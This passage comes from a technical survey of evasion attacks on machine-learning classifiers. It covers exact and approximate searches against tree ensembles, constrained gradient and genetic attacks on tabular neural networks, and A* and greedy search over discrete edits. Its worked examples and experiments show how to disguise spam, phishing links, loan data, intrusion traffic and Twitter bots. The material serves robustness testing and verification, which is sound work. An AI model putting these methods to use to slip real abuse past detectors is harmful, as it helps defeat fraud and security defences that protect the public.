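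A relation between features requires more, because the least costly value in one feature's interval may conflict with the value chosen for another. The program then needs a variable z for the actual value of each feature. For a feature that ranges from L to U, each test "z < τ" adds the constraints

L·p + τ(1 − p) ≤ z ≤ (τ − ε)p + U(1 − p),

where ε is a tiny number that keeps z strictly below the threshold when p is 1. The analyst can then declare z a whole number and add any linear rule, such as "open accounts ≤ total accounts" or "total debt = sum of the separate debts". The cost must now depend on z. For a sum of changes, each feature gets a variable b with −b ≤ z − x ≤ b, and the objective adds up the b's.

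*Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (2021) adds constraints of this kind to explain decisions to the people affected. Some keep the altered input plausible, and others limit how a person could change the original input to reach it.

### A faster search that can miss the minimum

Kantchelian and colleagues also give an approximate method, coordinate descent, which repeatedly makes the single-feature change that most improves the score. They find that change by symbolic prediction, which evaluates all the single-feature changes together instead of running the ensemble again for every feature and every possible new value.

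The method follows the input's path down each tree. At each test, it finds the leaf the input would reach if only that feature changed enough to reverse the result, and records the resulting change in the tree's value. Adding these changes over all trees gives the effect of each possible modification. This saves a lot of computation because a path in a tree of depth 4 tests at most four features, so in a 784-pixel image, at least 780 pixels cannot affect that tree's value when changed one at a time. The first version of the paper reports that an approximate search of this kind took less than a second per image.

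However, the method fails on the two-tree spam filter. From "free", the best single change is to add "meeting", which raises the score from −3 to −1. After that, neither "agenda" nor "invoice" helps by itself, so the search stops. Even if it continued and added both, the total cost would be 7, more than the evasion value of 6. The spammer would wrongly conclude that no disguise is worthwhile, although one exists at a cost of 4.

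### Trees and other models on handwritten digits

With the exact program, Kantchelian and colleagues could compare the evasion distance of trees with that of other classifiers. They trained seven models to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, using 11,876 images of 784 pixels each, and measured how far each of 100 correctly classified test images had to change before a model misclassified it.

The boosted ensemble had 1,000 trees of depth at most 4. The other models were a random forest, two linear classifiers, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, a neural network with three hidden layers, and a model that combines 30 linear classifiers for each digit. All but the two linear classifiers had similarly low error rates.

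The boosted trees and the random forest ranked at or near the bottom for robustness under all four distances. In the first version of the experiment, fooling the boosted trees took a median of 8 pixel changes, about half as many as fooling the combination of linear classifiers. The kernel machine appeared hardest to evade. The linear classifier trained to use few pixels was much easier to evade than the other linear classifier, because it put large weights on the pixels it kept.

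The comparison is slightly unfair to the trees. Their distances are exact minimums, but the researchers could only search heuristically for evasions of the neural network and the kernel machine, so the distances for those two may be too high. The comparison with the linear models and their combination is fair in this respect, because the solver found exact minimums for them too.

Solving the program for one image took from a few seconds to 30 minutes. But for an ensemble trained on its own evasions, the solver was still running after a day.

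### Special cases with fast exact answers

A single tree is easy to evade optimally. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) computes the distance from the input to the box of inputs that reach each leaf with the other label, then takes the smallest distance. This takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

Trees with one test, known as stumps, are another special case. A sum of stumps is a sum of functions of single features, so with additive costs the problem is the same as for naive Bayes. If the cost is the largest change to any one feature, the adversary can choose the best value of each feature separately, so the problem is easy.

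For general ensembles, Chen and colleagues draw a graph with a node for every leaf and a line between any two leaves whose boxes overlap. If every pair in a group of boxes overlaps, some point lies in all of them. A combination of one leaf per tree is therefore possible exactly when its leaves form a clique, a set of nodes all joined to one another. With K trees of at most n leaves each and d features, checking every clique takes time at most proportional to the smaller of nᴷ and (2Kn)ᵈ.

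That is manageable only with very few trees or very few features. For 100 trees with 16 leaves each, the second expression is about 10 million for two features and 10³⁵ for ten.

A designer can also train an ensemble to be easy to check for robustness to evasion. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) introduces large-spread ensembles, in which thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart, where k is the most the attacker can change a feature. The attacker can then use each feature against at most one tree, so an analyst can study the trees separately. Under majority voting, the attacker picks the trees that cost least to flip.

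*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the idea to boosted trees, whose values differ in size. Under additive costs, the attacker must therefore weigh the cost of attacking each tree against its effect on the score, which is the same knapsack problem as before with trees in place of words.

### Bounds for larger ensembles

If an exact answer takes too long, a defender can calculate a distance within which no evasion exists. Chen and colleagues do this in four steps:

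1. Choose a distance r and discard every leaf whose box lies further than r from the input.
2. Divide the trees into small groups and list the possible combinations of leaves within each group.
3. Add up the highest value available in each group. This total may combine leaves that cannot occur together, so it can be too high but never too low. If it is below zero, no evasion exists within r.
4. Repeat with a larger or smaller r to find the largest distance the method can guarantee.

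Larger groups give better bounds but take longer. When one group contains every tree, the answer is exact.

Zhang and colleagues' attack instead starts from any input that evades the ensemble. At each step, it switches to a different leaf in one tree, choosing the switch that brings the input closest to the original while still evading. Because each step moves directly to a new box, the attack avoids the corners where small steps get stuck.

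The table compares the two methods with the exact program on boosted ensembles, using the maximum change as the cost. The times for the exact program are from Chen and colleagues.

| Dataset | Trees | Exact time | Guaranteed distance, as share of minimum | Time | Attack distance, as multiple of minimum | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 0.012 s | 0.99 | 0.001 s | 1.06 | 0.001 s |
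| Web spam | 100 | 47 s | 0.66 | 0.4 s | 1.25 | 0.05 s |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 1,000 | 23 s | 0.81 | 0.6 s | 1.49 | 0.2 s |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 300 | 68 min | 0.79 | 1.3 s | 1.00 | 0.04 s |

The number of trees predicts difficulty poorly. The digit ensemble has more than three times as many trees as the particle physics ensemble, but its trees have a maximum depth of 4 instead of 8, so it has at most 16,000 leaves, while the particle physics ensemble can have up to 76,800. The minimum change needed to evade the digit ensemble averaged 0.057 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 15 of 255 brightness steps.

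Chen and colleagues also let the binary variables take fractional values. The same relaxation gave a close bound for the four-word naive Bayes filter, but for these ensembles the lower bound was at most 31 per cent of the minimum distance, and computing it often took nearly as long as solving the exact program.

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) improves the bounds with a search called Veritas. Veritas builds combinations of leaves one tree at a time, always extending the combination with the highest possible total. This total is the sum of the leaves chosen so far and the best compatible leaf in each remaining tree. The user can stop the search at any time and get upper and lower bounds on the ensemble's score. On randomly generated problems with 25 to 500 trees, Veritas found the exact optimum three to five times as often as Chen and colleagues' method.

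Veritas can also enforce some constraints during the search. Devos and colleagues used it to find a few extra words that would most increase a model's predicted view count for a YouTube video. A spammer choosing words to add to an email has the same problem.

Testing a classifier means solving the evasion problem for many inputs. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) observe that evasions of a given ensemble tend to change the same small set of features. They identify that set from the first inputs and use it to speed up the search on the rest.

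Work on explaining decisions continues to produce new solvers. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) uses constraint programming, which works directly with lists of possible values, and compares it with integer programming and logic solvers on ten datasets. *CERBO* (2026) certifies that a rejected person can reverse the decision within a budget. For ensembles of up to 1,000 trees, it takes a median of 7.8 milliseconds per person. Certification is faster and easier than finding the minimum because it only has to show that some change within the budget works.

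### Are tree ensembles easy to evade?

The digit experiment suggested that they are, but a recent test on network traffic suggests otherwise. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), intrusion detectors built from a random forest and from XGBoost still caught 99.8 and 99.3 per cent of the altered attack traffic under a black-box attack with a large budget. However, that attack tried only the two ends of each feature's allowed range, so it could have missed a narrow box in between.

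The researchers therefore also solved the exact program. They allowed changes only to features an attacker controls, kept counts as whole numbers, and required each minimum to be no greater than the mean and each mean to be below the maximum. They tested up to 200 traffic records for each type of attack in each of five runs, at two budgets. The solver found only 55 evasions. It left 49 cases undecided, either because time ran out or because its solution failed on the actual classifier. Solutions can fail this way because solvers allow small numerical errors, so every solution needs checking on the classifier.

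The adversary could set every pixel independently in the digit experiment, but in the network traffic experiment it could change only some features and had to keep them consistent. This may account for some of the difference in results, although the exact search cannot show why the detectors held up. The result also does not extend to security data in general. In tests of cybersecurity classifiers, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) finds that XGBoost is highly susceptible to random search guided by the classifier's scores.

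## Neural networks and tabular data: gradient search under constraints

A neural network passes an input through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values it receives and applies a fixed function to the sum. The most common function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The network's score usually varies continuously with the input, so an adversary can follow the gradient, which does not work against trees. But many small changes to tabular data produce inputs that cannot exist, and the gradient does not rule these out.

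### Following the gradient to a small change

Suppose a loan applicant has 2 open accounts and 3 accounts in total, and a lender's network gives the application a risk score 6 points above the threshold for rejection. Near this application, the score falls by 3 points for each additional open account reported and by 2 points for each increase of 1 in the reported total. The applicant can misreport both numbers, and the cost of doing so is the Euclidean distance between the true and reported values.

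Write g(x) for the amount by which the score exceeds the threshold and ∇g(x) for its gradient, the list of slopes. If the slopes stayed constant, the smallest change that closes the gap would be

δ = −g(x) ∇g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖².

In this example, the change is 6 × (3, 2) / 13, which adds 1.38 open accounts and 0.92 total accounts at a cost of 1.66. In a real network the gradient changes as the input moves, so the attack takes a step, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the input crosses the threshold. DeepFool, a 2016 attack, works this way. If the input ends up well past the threshold, the attacker can shrink the change by moving the input back towards the original until it only just passes.

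The 2013 attack by Biggio and colleagues lowers the classifier's score as far as possible within a fixed maximum distance. Each round takes a step of fixed length against the gradient. If the step leaves the allowed region, the attack moves the point back to the region's edge. In their test on malicious PDF files, 5 to 10 added keywords were almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, while neural networks seemed much more robust. The networks' scores were nearly flat far from the threshold, so for many files the search could not start. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that rewards resemblance to known legitimate files. This gave the search a direction and let it evade the networks far more often, although the less direct route can require more changes.

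Carlini and Wagner (2017) put the distance and the score into one objective. In simplified form, their attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(0, g(x + δ)).

The constant c sets how much weight the remaining score gets relative to distance. In the loan example, if c is below 0.92, the best solution stops short of the threshold and the lender still rejects the application. Any larger c gives the smallest evasion. The attacker doesn't know the right value in advance and finds it by trial. Later attacks avoid this search by adjusting the allowed distance at every step, reducing it when the current point evades the classifier and increasing it when it doesn't.

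### Why a failed attack proves little

The cost of an evasion found by an attack is only an upper bound on the minimum cost. If the attack finds no evasion, the search may have missed one that exists.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) attacked a classifier of handwritten Japanese characters, allowing each pixel to change by up to 20 of 255 brightness steps. The classifier was still 81 per cent accurate under a gradient attack, but only 9 per cent accurate under an attack that estimated the slope by comparing the loss at pairs of points on either side of the input. The gradient existed but pointed in unhelpful directions, a problem known as gradient masking.

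Yadav and colleagues also estimated the smallest successful change for each of 388 clothing images. They ran a fixed-budget attack repeatedly, lowering the budget after a success and raising it after a failure. For the median image, evading a kernel machine, which scores an input by its similarity to each training example, took a larger change than evading neural networks trained on attacks. However, this comparison is a ratio of two upper bounds, so the true ratio could be higher or lower. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks developed for neural networks might overstate the robustness of kernel machines, though they think this unlikely.

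### Lower bounds from the network's own equations

For a ReLU network, a mixed-integer linear program can supply a lower bound, because each unit is linear once we know whether it is on or off. Let a be the unit's weighted sum, z its output, and L and U the lowest and highest values that a can take, with L below zero and U above it. With a binary variable p, the unit becomes

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ U·p, z ≤ a − L(1 − p).

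These constraints force z to equal a if p is 1 and to equal 0 if p is 0. The rest of the network is already linear.

Consider a network with one feature x, which starts at 0 and can rise to 4, and one unit with a = x − 1. The malicious score is 2 − z, and the input evades the network when the score is zero or less. The sum a ranges from −1 to 3, so the program is to

minimise x subject to z ≥ 2, z ≥ x − 1, z ≤ 3p and z ≤ (x − 1) + (1 − p).

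If p is 0, z is 0 and no evasion is possible. If p is 1, z equals x − 1, so x must be at least 3 and the minimum cost is 3. The unit is off at x = 0, so a gradient attack starting there would find a slope of zero, and the network would wrongly appear robust.

Letting p take fractional values gives a valid lower bound more quickly, but a looser one. The constraints then allow z to be as high as 0.75x, so x must be at least 2.67. If x has to be a whole number, the bound rises to 3, which settles the question.

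The other approach fixes a budget and bounds the score over every input within it. Suppose the score is 1.5 minus the outputs of two units whose sums are x − 1 and 1 − x, and that x can be anything from 0 to 2. Each output can reach 1, so bounding them separately gives a lowest score of −0.5, which does not rule out an evasion. But the two units are never on together, so if we split the range at x = 1, one unit is off in each half. The score is then at least 0.5 throughout, and no evasion exists.

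In branch and bound, a verifier keeps splitting the range, or fixing units as on or off, until it has ruled out an evasion in every part, found one, or run out of time. In the worst case, the number of parts doubles with every unit that could be either on or off. A small budget is usually easier to verify than a large one because it leaves fewer such units. Yadav and colleagues say they estimate distances with attacks because such proofs are difficult.

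### What rounding does to an evasion

The loan applicant's best continuous change produces 3.38 open accounts and 3.92 total accounts. Real applications list whole numbers of accounts, and open accounts cannot outnumber total accounts. The table shows the results of rounding these values in different ways. The score must fall by at least 6.

| Open accounts | Total accounts | Fall in score | Cost | Result |
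|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.38 | 3.92 | 6 | 1.66 | approved, but not whole numbers |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.41 | rejected |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 2.00 | approved, but more open accounts than total |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2.24 | approved and valid |

Rounding the continuous solution to the nearest whole numbers undoes the evasion. Rounding up only the feature with the steeper slope keeps the evasion but breaks the relation. The minimum-cost valid evasion has a cost of 2.24, about a third more than the continuous solution. Rounding each of n features up or down can produce 2ⁿ different inputs, and the best valid input may not be among them.

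Categorical and yes-or-no features can cause a worse error. Ben-Tov and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that records whether a web page uses the mailto function, which opens the visitor's email program. An attack might set this feature to 0.5. Suppose a network's malicious score is 4|x − 0.5| − 1, which two ReLU units can produce. The score is −1 at 0.5 but 1 at both valid values, 0 and 1, so the attack reports an evasion even though no valid value evades the network. An invalid evasion gives no upper bound on the true minimum cost.

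As with tree ensembles, a mixed-integer program can avoid these errors by including whole-number features and linear relations. This is harder for large networks and for nonlinear relations, such as a debt-to-income ratio, so most tests on tabular data use attacks designed to satisfy the constraints during the search.

### Constraints as penalties

To make a gradient search respect a rule, the attacker can turn the rule into a penalty. The rule a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b), which is zero when the rule holds and otherwise measures how badly it fails. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, use such penalties in an attack called CAPGD. Its inputs are a trained network, the original features, a list of constraints and a maximum Euclidean distance. It tries to increase the network's loss, which is high when the network gets the answer wrong, minus the sum of the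 penalties:

1. Start once from the original input and once from a random point within the allowed distance.
2. Take a step along the gradient, keeping some momentum from the previous step. If the result is too far from the original, move it back within the allowed distance.
3. Recompute any feature that a formula determines, such as total debt from the separate debts.
4. At set checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps improved the objective, or if the best value has stopped improving.

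The output is an altered input, which counts as a success only if it evades the network and satisfies every constraint.

A weakness of this search is that it can break a rule to get a better score. In the loan example, reporting one more open account lowers the risk score by 3 points but adds at most 1 to the penalty for exceeding the total. If the score and the penalty have equal weight, breaking the rule improves the search's objective. The third step doesn't correct this because it repairs only equations, and this rule is an inequality.

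Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, let the price of breaking a rule rise during the search. Their attack, CAPx, takes the same kind of inputs but looks for the smallest change instead of the most damaging one within a budget. Leaving aside an adjustment for constraints that hold with room to spare, it minimises

½‖δ‖² + Σⱼ (λⱼvⱼ + ½ρⱼvⱼ²),

where vⱼ is the amount by which constraint j fails. Evading the classifier is one of the constraints. Each λⱼ is a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a price per unit of violation. After every gradient step on δ, the attack raises each λⱼ in proportion to the current violation. At intervals it also multiplies ρⱼ by a fixed factor, up to a cap, for constraints that still fail. Eventually breaking a rule costs more than it gains.

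CAPx returns a single change, which may be only a local minimum. It also requires differentiable constraints and treats every feature as continuous, so it cannot directly rule out fractional values such as 3.38 accounts.

### Genetic search and repair

MOEVA is a genetic search that scores each candidate separately on the classifier's probability for the true class, the size of the change and the total penalty (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025, *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*). It starts with a population of altered copies of the input. In each round, it combines and randomly mutates them, then keeps those that offer the best compromises between the three scores. It returns the candidates that survive the last round. MOEVA needs the classifier's scores but not its gradients, so it also works on tree ensembles. However, it is slow, and its results depend on the population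 size and the number of rounds.

Simonetto and colleagues' CAA attack runs CAPGD first, then runs MOEVA only on the inputs for which CAPGD found no adversarial example.

Another option is to find an evasion first and repair it afterwards. CaFA, Ben-Tov and colleagues' system, takes a network, a sample of data and the permitted values of each feature. It works in three stages:

1. Mine relations between features from the data.
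2. Run a gradient search that treats each feature according to its type and keeps it within its permitted values.
3. If the result breaks a mined relation, free some of the features and use a SAT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to choose new values for them.

The output satisfies the mined rules, but the final repair stage can undo the evasion. Ben-Tov and colleagues reduce this risk by using a gradient search that breaks fewer relations than earlier attacks did, and repair heuristics that favour keeping the input misclassified. Mining can also be a bottleneck, and Djilani and colleagues did not use CaFA because their datasets had too many constraints for its mining program.

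*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues, 2025) replaces the SAT solver with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data. Its method, CARDIFF, alternates a few gradient steps against the classifier with a few denoising steps. The denoising steps pull the input back towards realistic data, and each includes a small move that reduces constraint violations, though some may remain. The constraints must be smooth, so the method cannot enforce logical rules directly. If the input starts too far from real data, the denoising can move it to the wrong place.

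### Success, validity and cost

A test of these attacks can measure how often the classifier errs, how many of the altered inputs are valid, and the cost of the changes. Published results often merge two of these measures into one number. Simonetto and colleagues count an invalid output as a failed attack, so their robust accuracy combines the first two. They use cost only as a limit, set at a Euclidean distance of 0.5.

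They tested five types of neural network on four datasets: phishing links, loan applications, intensive-care records and botnet traffic. They attacked only inputs from the critical class, such as phishing links or rejected loans. The table gives the percentage still classified correctly for some of the networks.

| Data and network | Unaltered | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, RLN | 94.4 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 10.8 |
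| Loans, VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
| Loans, STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Botnet, RLN | 97.8 | 97.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

CAPGD was a large improvement on earlier gradient attacks. It evaded the classifier on every input where either of two older methods succeeded, and on 6,597 inputs where both failed. It took 1 to 9 seconds per test, compared with 48 to 165 for MOEVA.

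On the botnet dataset, which has 360 constraints, CAPGD found no valid evasion for any of the five networks. A tester who used only gradients would have rated TabNet as perfectly robust, although MOEVA could disguise every input. RLN also looked robust until the genetic search ran for 1,000 rounds instead of 100, which cut its accuracy from 94 per cent to zero. Increasing the allowed distance made little difference on this dataset, which suggests that the hard part was finding valid inputs rather than getting far enough from the original.

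The ranking of attacks also depends on how long they run. Nishad and colleagues compared CAPx with MOEVA at a maximum distance of 0.4, counting only evasions that met the constraints. In the shorter test, both attacks ran for 300 rounds and MOEVA used a population of 64. In the longer test, both ran for 625 rounds and MOEVA used a population of 640. The table shows the percentage of inputs for which each attack succeeded.

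| Data | CAPx, short | MOEVA, short | CAPx, long | MOEVA, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 45.2 | 19.4 | 56.6 | 69.4 |
| Network traffic | 83.8 | 63.4 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| Medical devices | 97.8 | 95.2 | 97.4 | 97.0 |
| Water treatment | 91.2 | 89.0 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| Water distribution | 25.6 | 3.8 | 28.8 | 28.0 |

CAPx had the highest success rate in every short test, but MOEVA had a clearly higher one on loans when it had more time. On loans, MOEVA took about 2 seconds per round and CAPx took a third of a second. The comparison counts successes within a fixed distance, so it does not show which attack found smaller changes, even though CAPx searches for the smallest one.

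The water results also depend on a constraint learned from data. Nishad and colleagues found a weighted sum of the sensor readings that stays close to zero in normal operation. They required altered readings to keep this sum no higher than its average plus one standard deviation. If the sum follows a bell curve, about one in six genuine readings exceeds that limit, so the constraint may exclude some feasible evasions.

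A related attack, CAPX, finds one change that works for many inputs, which would spread the effort of the search over all of them. On new inputs, a single change succeeded for 75.4 per cent of the medical-device data but only 2.9 per cent of the loans. Nishad and colleagues ran this test on normal inputs, so it measures how easily an attacker could cause false alarms rather than hide an attack.

Dogoulis and colleagues report success and validity separately, which shows how much the two can differ. They attacked a loan-application classifier whose inputs must satisfy six relations, and measured violation as the sum of the squared errors in those relations.

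| Attack | Robust accuracy | Constraint violation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack without constraints | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| CPGD, the predecessor of CAPGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

CAPGD is the strongest attack by accuracy alone, but it has by far the largest violations. The accuracy figures apparently include invalid inputs, which Simonetto and colleagues would count as failures. Because the errors are squared, a few extreme inputs could account for most of CAPGD's total. The share of inputs that satisfy all six relations would be more informative, since a real lender's system might reject an application with even a small inconsistency. These results don't show which attack is best on that measure.

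### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a large network trained in advance on artificial tables. To classify a new row, it takes the row and a set of labelled examples as input and needs no further training. Djilani and colleagues tested two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with up to 10,000 examples each, using the same distance limit of 0.5 and running CAA with five random seeds. Only the genetic part of CAA applies to tree ensembles. The table gives the percentage of the critical class that each model identified before and after the attack.

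| Model | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| STG network | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |
| RLN network | 68.1 → 0.0 | 94.4 → 10.6 | 77.5 → 60.9 |

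The foundation models were about as easy to evade as XGBoost and much easier than STG, the most robust network in the test, so pretraining on many synthetic tables gave no obvious protection.

Even these figures probably overstate robustness. On the phishing data, TabICL identified 82.9 per cent of the altered inputs after the gradient attack, but only 20.2 per cent after the genetic search. The table uses 100 rounds of genetic search, and raising the number from 50 to 200 more than halved both foundation models' accuracy on those data.

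An attacker may not need access to the foundation model. Djilani and colleagues altered loan applications to evade VIME, an ordinary neural network, and then gave them to the foundation models. TabPFNv2 identified 9.9 per cent of them and TabICL 8.8 per cent. TabICL identified slightly more, 10.1 per cent, when the attack targeted it directly, so the direct attack must have missed some evasions that existed within the same budget.

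### Kernel machines on tabular data

Yadav and colleagues used CaFA to compare a neural network with two kernel methods on three tabular datasets. The kernel methods were kernel ridge regression and a recursive feature machine, which also learns which features matter most when it compares inputs. The table gives accuracy after the repair stage at the middle of three attack budgets.

| Model | Phishing | Bank marketing | Adult (income) |
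|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 38.1% | 80.8% | 61.3% |
| Kernel ridge regression | 36.8% | 85.6% | 45.4% |
| Recursive feature machine | 56.4% | 66.2% | 33.7% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are more robust on the phishing and bank data, while the neural network is more robust on the income data. On the phishing and bank data, this holds only for the better kernel method, which is different for each dataset.

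The accuracy figures also cover only the altered inputs that satisfied the mined constraints. On the bank data, before the repair stage, the neural network's accuracy rose from 87.8 per cent without an attack to 90.3 per cent under the weakest one. Kernel ridge regression's accuracy rose from 89.5 to 91.9 per cent as the attack budget grew. A larger budget cannot make an optimal attack less successful on the same inputs, so each figure most likely covers a different set of inputs. A fair comparison of the models would have to count every original input and treat any altered input that violates the constraints as a failed attack.

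## Search over discrete changes, and search using only the classifier's answers

A gradient attack treats features as continuous and then has to repair impossible values, such as half a word. The alternative is to search only among inputs that the adversary can produce. *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) treats this search as a shortest-path problem.

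Each input is a node in a "transformation graph". An edge runs from one input to another if a single permitted edit turns the first into the second, and the edge's length is the cost of that edit. The least-cost evasion is the nearest node that the classifier labels innocent. Edits that the adversary cannot make have no edge, and costs do not have to be additive. In the four-word filter, a stock sentence that adds "meeting" and "agenda" together is one more edge, of length 3.

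Uniform-cost search examines inputs in order of their distance from the original and stops at the first innocent one. It always finds the minimum, but with many features it may have to examine a huge number of inputs first. The bot detector in Kulynych and colleagues' experiments, for example, allows about 10¹⁶ different accounts. They illustrate the problem with a smaller detector that has two features, each of which can move up or down by at most 30 steps. They count 4³⁰ nodes for this example, but that figure counts sequences of edits, many of which lead to the same account, and there are only 61 × 61 = 3,721 different accounts.

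### A* search

A* reduces the work by estimating the remaining cost, h, of getting from each input it has reached to an evasion. It always continues from the input with the lowest sum of the cost so far and h. (One table in the paper uses the cost of the latest edit instead of the cost so far, which would not guarantee a minimum-cost evasion.) The estimate is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining cost.

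With an admissible estimate, the first evasion that A* selects has the lowest possible cost. Suppose A* is about to select an evasion that costs 4, but another costs less. The shortest path to the better evasion must include a message that A* has reached but not yet continued from. Since h never overestimates, that message's total is at most the cost of the better evasion, which is below 4, so A* would have continued from that message first.

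To get an admissible estimate, Kulynych and colleagues let every feature vary continuously, even if the result is not a real input, and compute how far the input would have to move to evade the classifier. Allowing more changes cannot raise the minimum, so this distance never exceeds the true remaining cost, provided that no edit costs less than the distance it covers. Any proven lower bound on this distance also works, including the bounds for neural networks in the previous section. For a linear classifier with additive costs, the distance is the gap divided by the largest gain per unit of cost. In the four-word filter, that largest gain is 0.90 per unit of cost, from "agenda".

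| Words added to "free" | Cost so far | Estimate h | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 3.18 | 3.18 |
| agenda | 2 | 1.18 | 3.18 |
| invoice | 2 | 1.63 | 3.63 |
| meeting | 3 | 0.73 | 3.73 |
| agenda, invoice | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| meeting, agenda | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A* starts from "free", continues from "agenda" and reaches the evasion that costs 4. Without rounding, it would still have to try "invoice" and "meeting", because their estimated totals are below 4. But all costs here are whole numbers, so we can round each estimate up. Every remaining total is then at least 4, and the search can stop after two steps.

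### Results on Twitter bots

Kulynych and colleagues attacked a logistic regression model, a kind of linear classifier, that told bots from people with 88 per cent accuracy. They divided each numeric feature into 20 ranges and counted a move to a neighbouring range as one change. For the 41 test accounts that the model labelled as bots, the minimum number of changes needed for the model to label an account human averaged 2.2, or 3.9 if the model had to be at least 75 per cent confident in that label.

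These minimums were up to 26 times the continuous distance, and up to 486 times in the high-confidence test. The continuous distance is a valid lower bound on robustness, but it sometimes greatly underestimates it.

A* examined up to 32 times fewer accounts than uniform-cost search, but the saving depended on its estimate of the remaining cost. When the researchers measured cost as the sum of changes to the encoded features, each edit cost 2 and the estimate averaged 2.18. When they used the largest change instead, each edit cost 1 and the estimate averaged 0.059, so A* did little better than uniform-cost search.

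An adversary who wants a faster search can multiply the estimate by a number greater than 1, such as 5. The search then goes more directly to an evasion, but that evasion may cost up to five times the minimum. This made the search about a thousand times faster, and every evasion it found in the basic test still had the minimum cost.

The costs in the graph can also be prices in dollars. Kulynych and colleagues priced each extra tweet or reply at $2 and each like or retweet at $0.025, and allowed no other changes. An evasion existed for 70 per cent of the accounts, at a minimum cost that averaged $35.70 and ranged from 2 cents to $281.60. The other accounts, most of which the model had confidently labelled as bots, had no evasion at any price.

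### Greedy search

Hill climbing keeps only the best input found so far and never returns to those it discarded. On the Twitter data, it found a minimum-cost input in every basic test, and in the high-confidence test its results had at most 1.2 times the minimum cost. It isn't guaranteed to do as well elsewhere.

Coordinate-greedy search is a similar method. As *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) describes it, the search tries to minimise

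score(x′) + λ · W(x, x′),

where the score is high for malicious inputs and λ sets the weight of cost. It picks a feature at random, gives it the best value while holding the others fixed, and repeats until no single change helps.

This search can stop at a local optimum, as in the two-tree spam filter, where "agenda" and "invoice" help only when both are present. With λ = 0.8, a search that starts from "free" never moves, but one that starts from a message containing both words keeps them. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (2016) therefore repeats the search from random starting points, and reports that the chance of missing the optimum fell quickly as restarts were added.

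Restarts don't help when the optimum of this objective is not the least-cost evasion. For the four-word naive Bayes filter, the objective is a sum of separate terms, so the search always finds the optimum by adding every word whose gain per unit of cost exceeds λ. As λ falls, the search adds "agenda", then "meeting", then "invoice". The least-cost evasion adds only "agenda" and "invoice", so no value of λ produces it.

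Greedy selection does carry a guarantee if the changes have diminishing returns. Let f(S) be the innocent score after the adversary makes the set of changes S. The function is submodular if a change never helps more when added to a larger set:

f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T) whenever S is contained in T and i is not in T.

Suppose that changes have diminishing returns and never lower the score f, and that the best set of m changes would raise f by Δ. At each step, at least one of those m changes would add at least 1/m of the increase still needed to reach Δ, and greedy selection picks a change at least as good. After m steps, greedy selection has therefore achieved at least 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent, of Δ, and after 3m steps at least 95 per cent.

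*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proves that two kinds of text classifier have this property, a simplified convolutional network and a recurrent network that carries only a single number from word to word. Both are far simpler than the networks people use in practice. The guarantee also concerns the score reached with a fixed number of changes, so it does not bound the cost of an evasion. If the best m changes only just cross the threshold, m changes that achieve 63 per cent of their effect leave the message blocked.

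The two-tree filter is not submodular, because "invoice" contributes nothing by itself but 4 points after "agenda". *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) gives a counterexample to submodularity for image classifiers, but finds that greedy and local search still reach about the same loss as a gradient attack. *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (2022) relies on a weaker form of submodularity for categorical data.

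### An adversary who sees only labels

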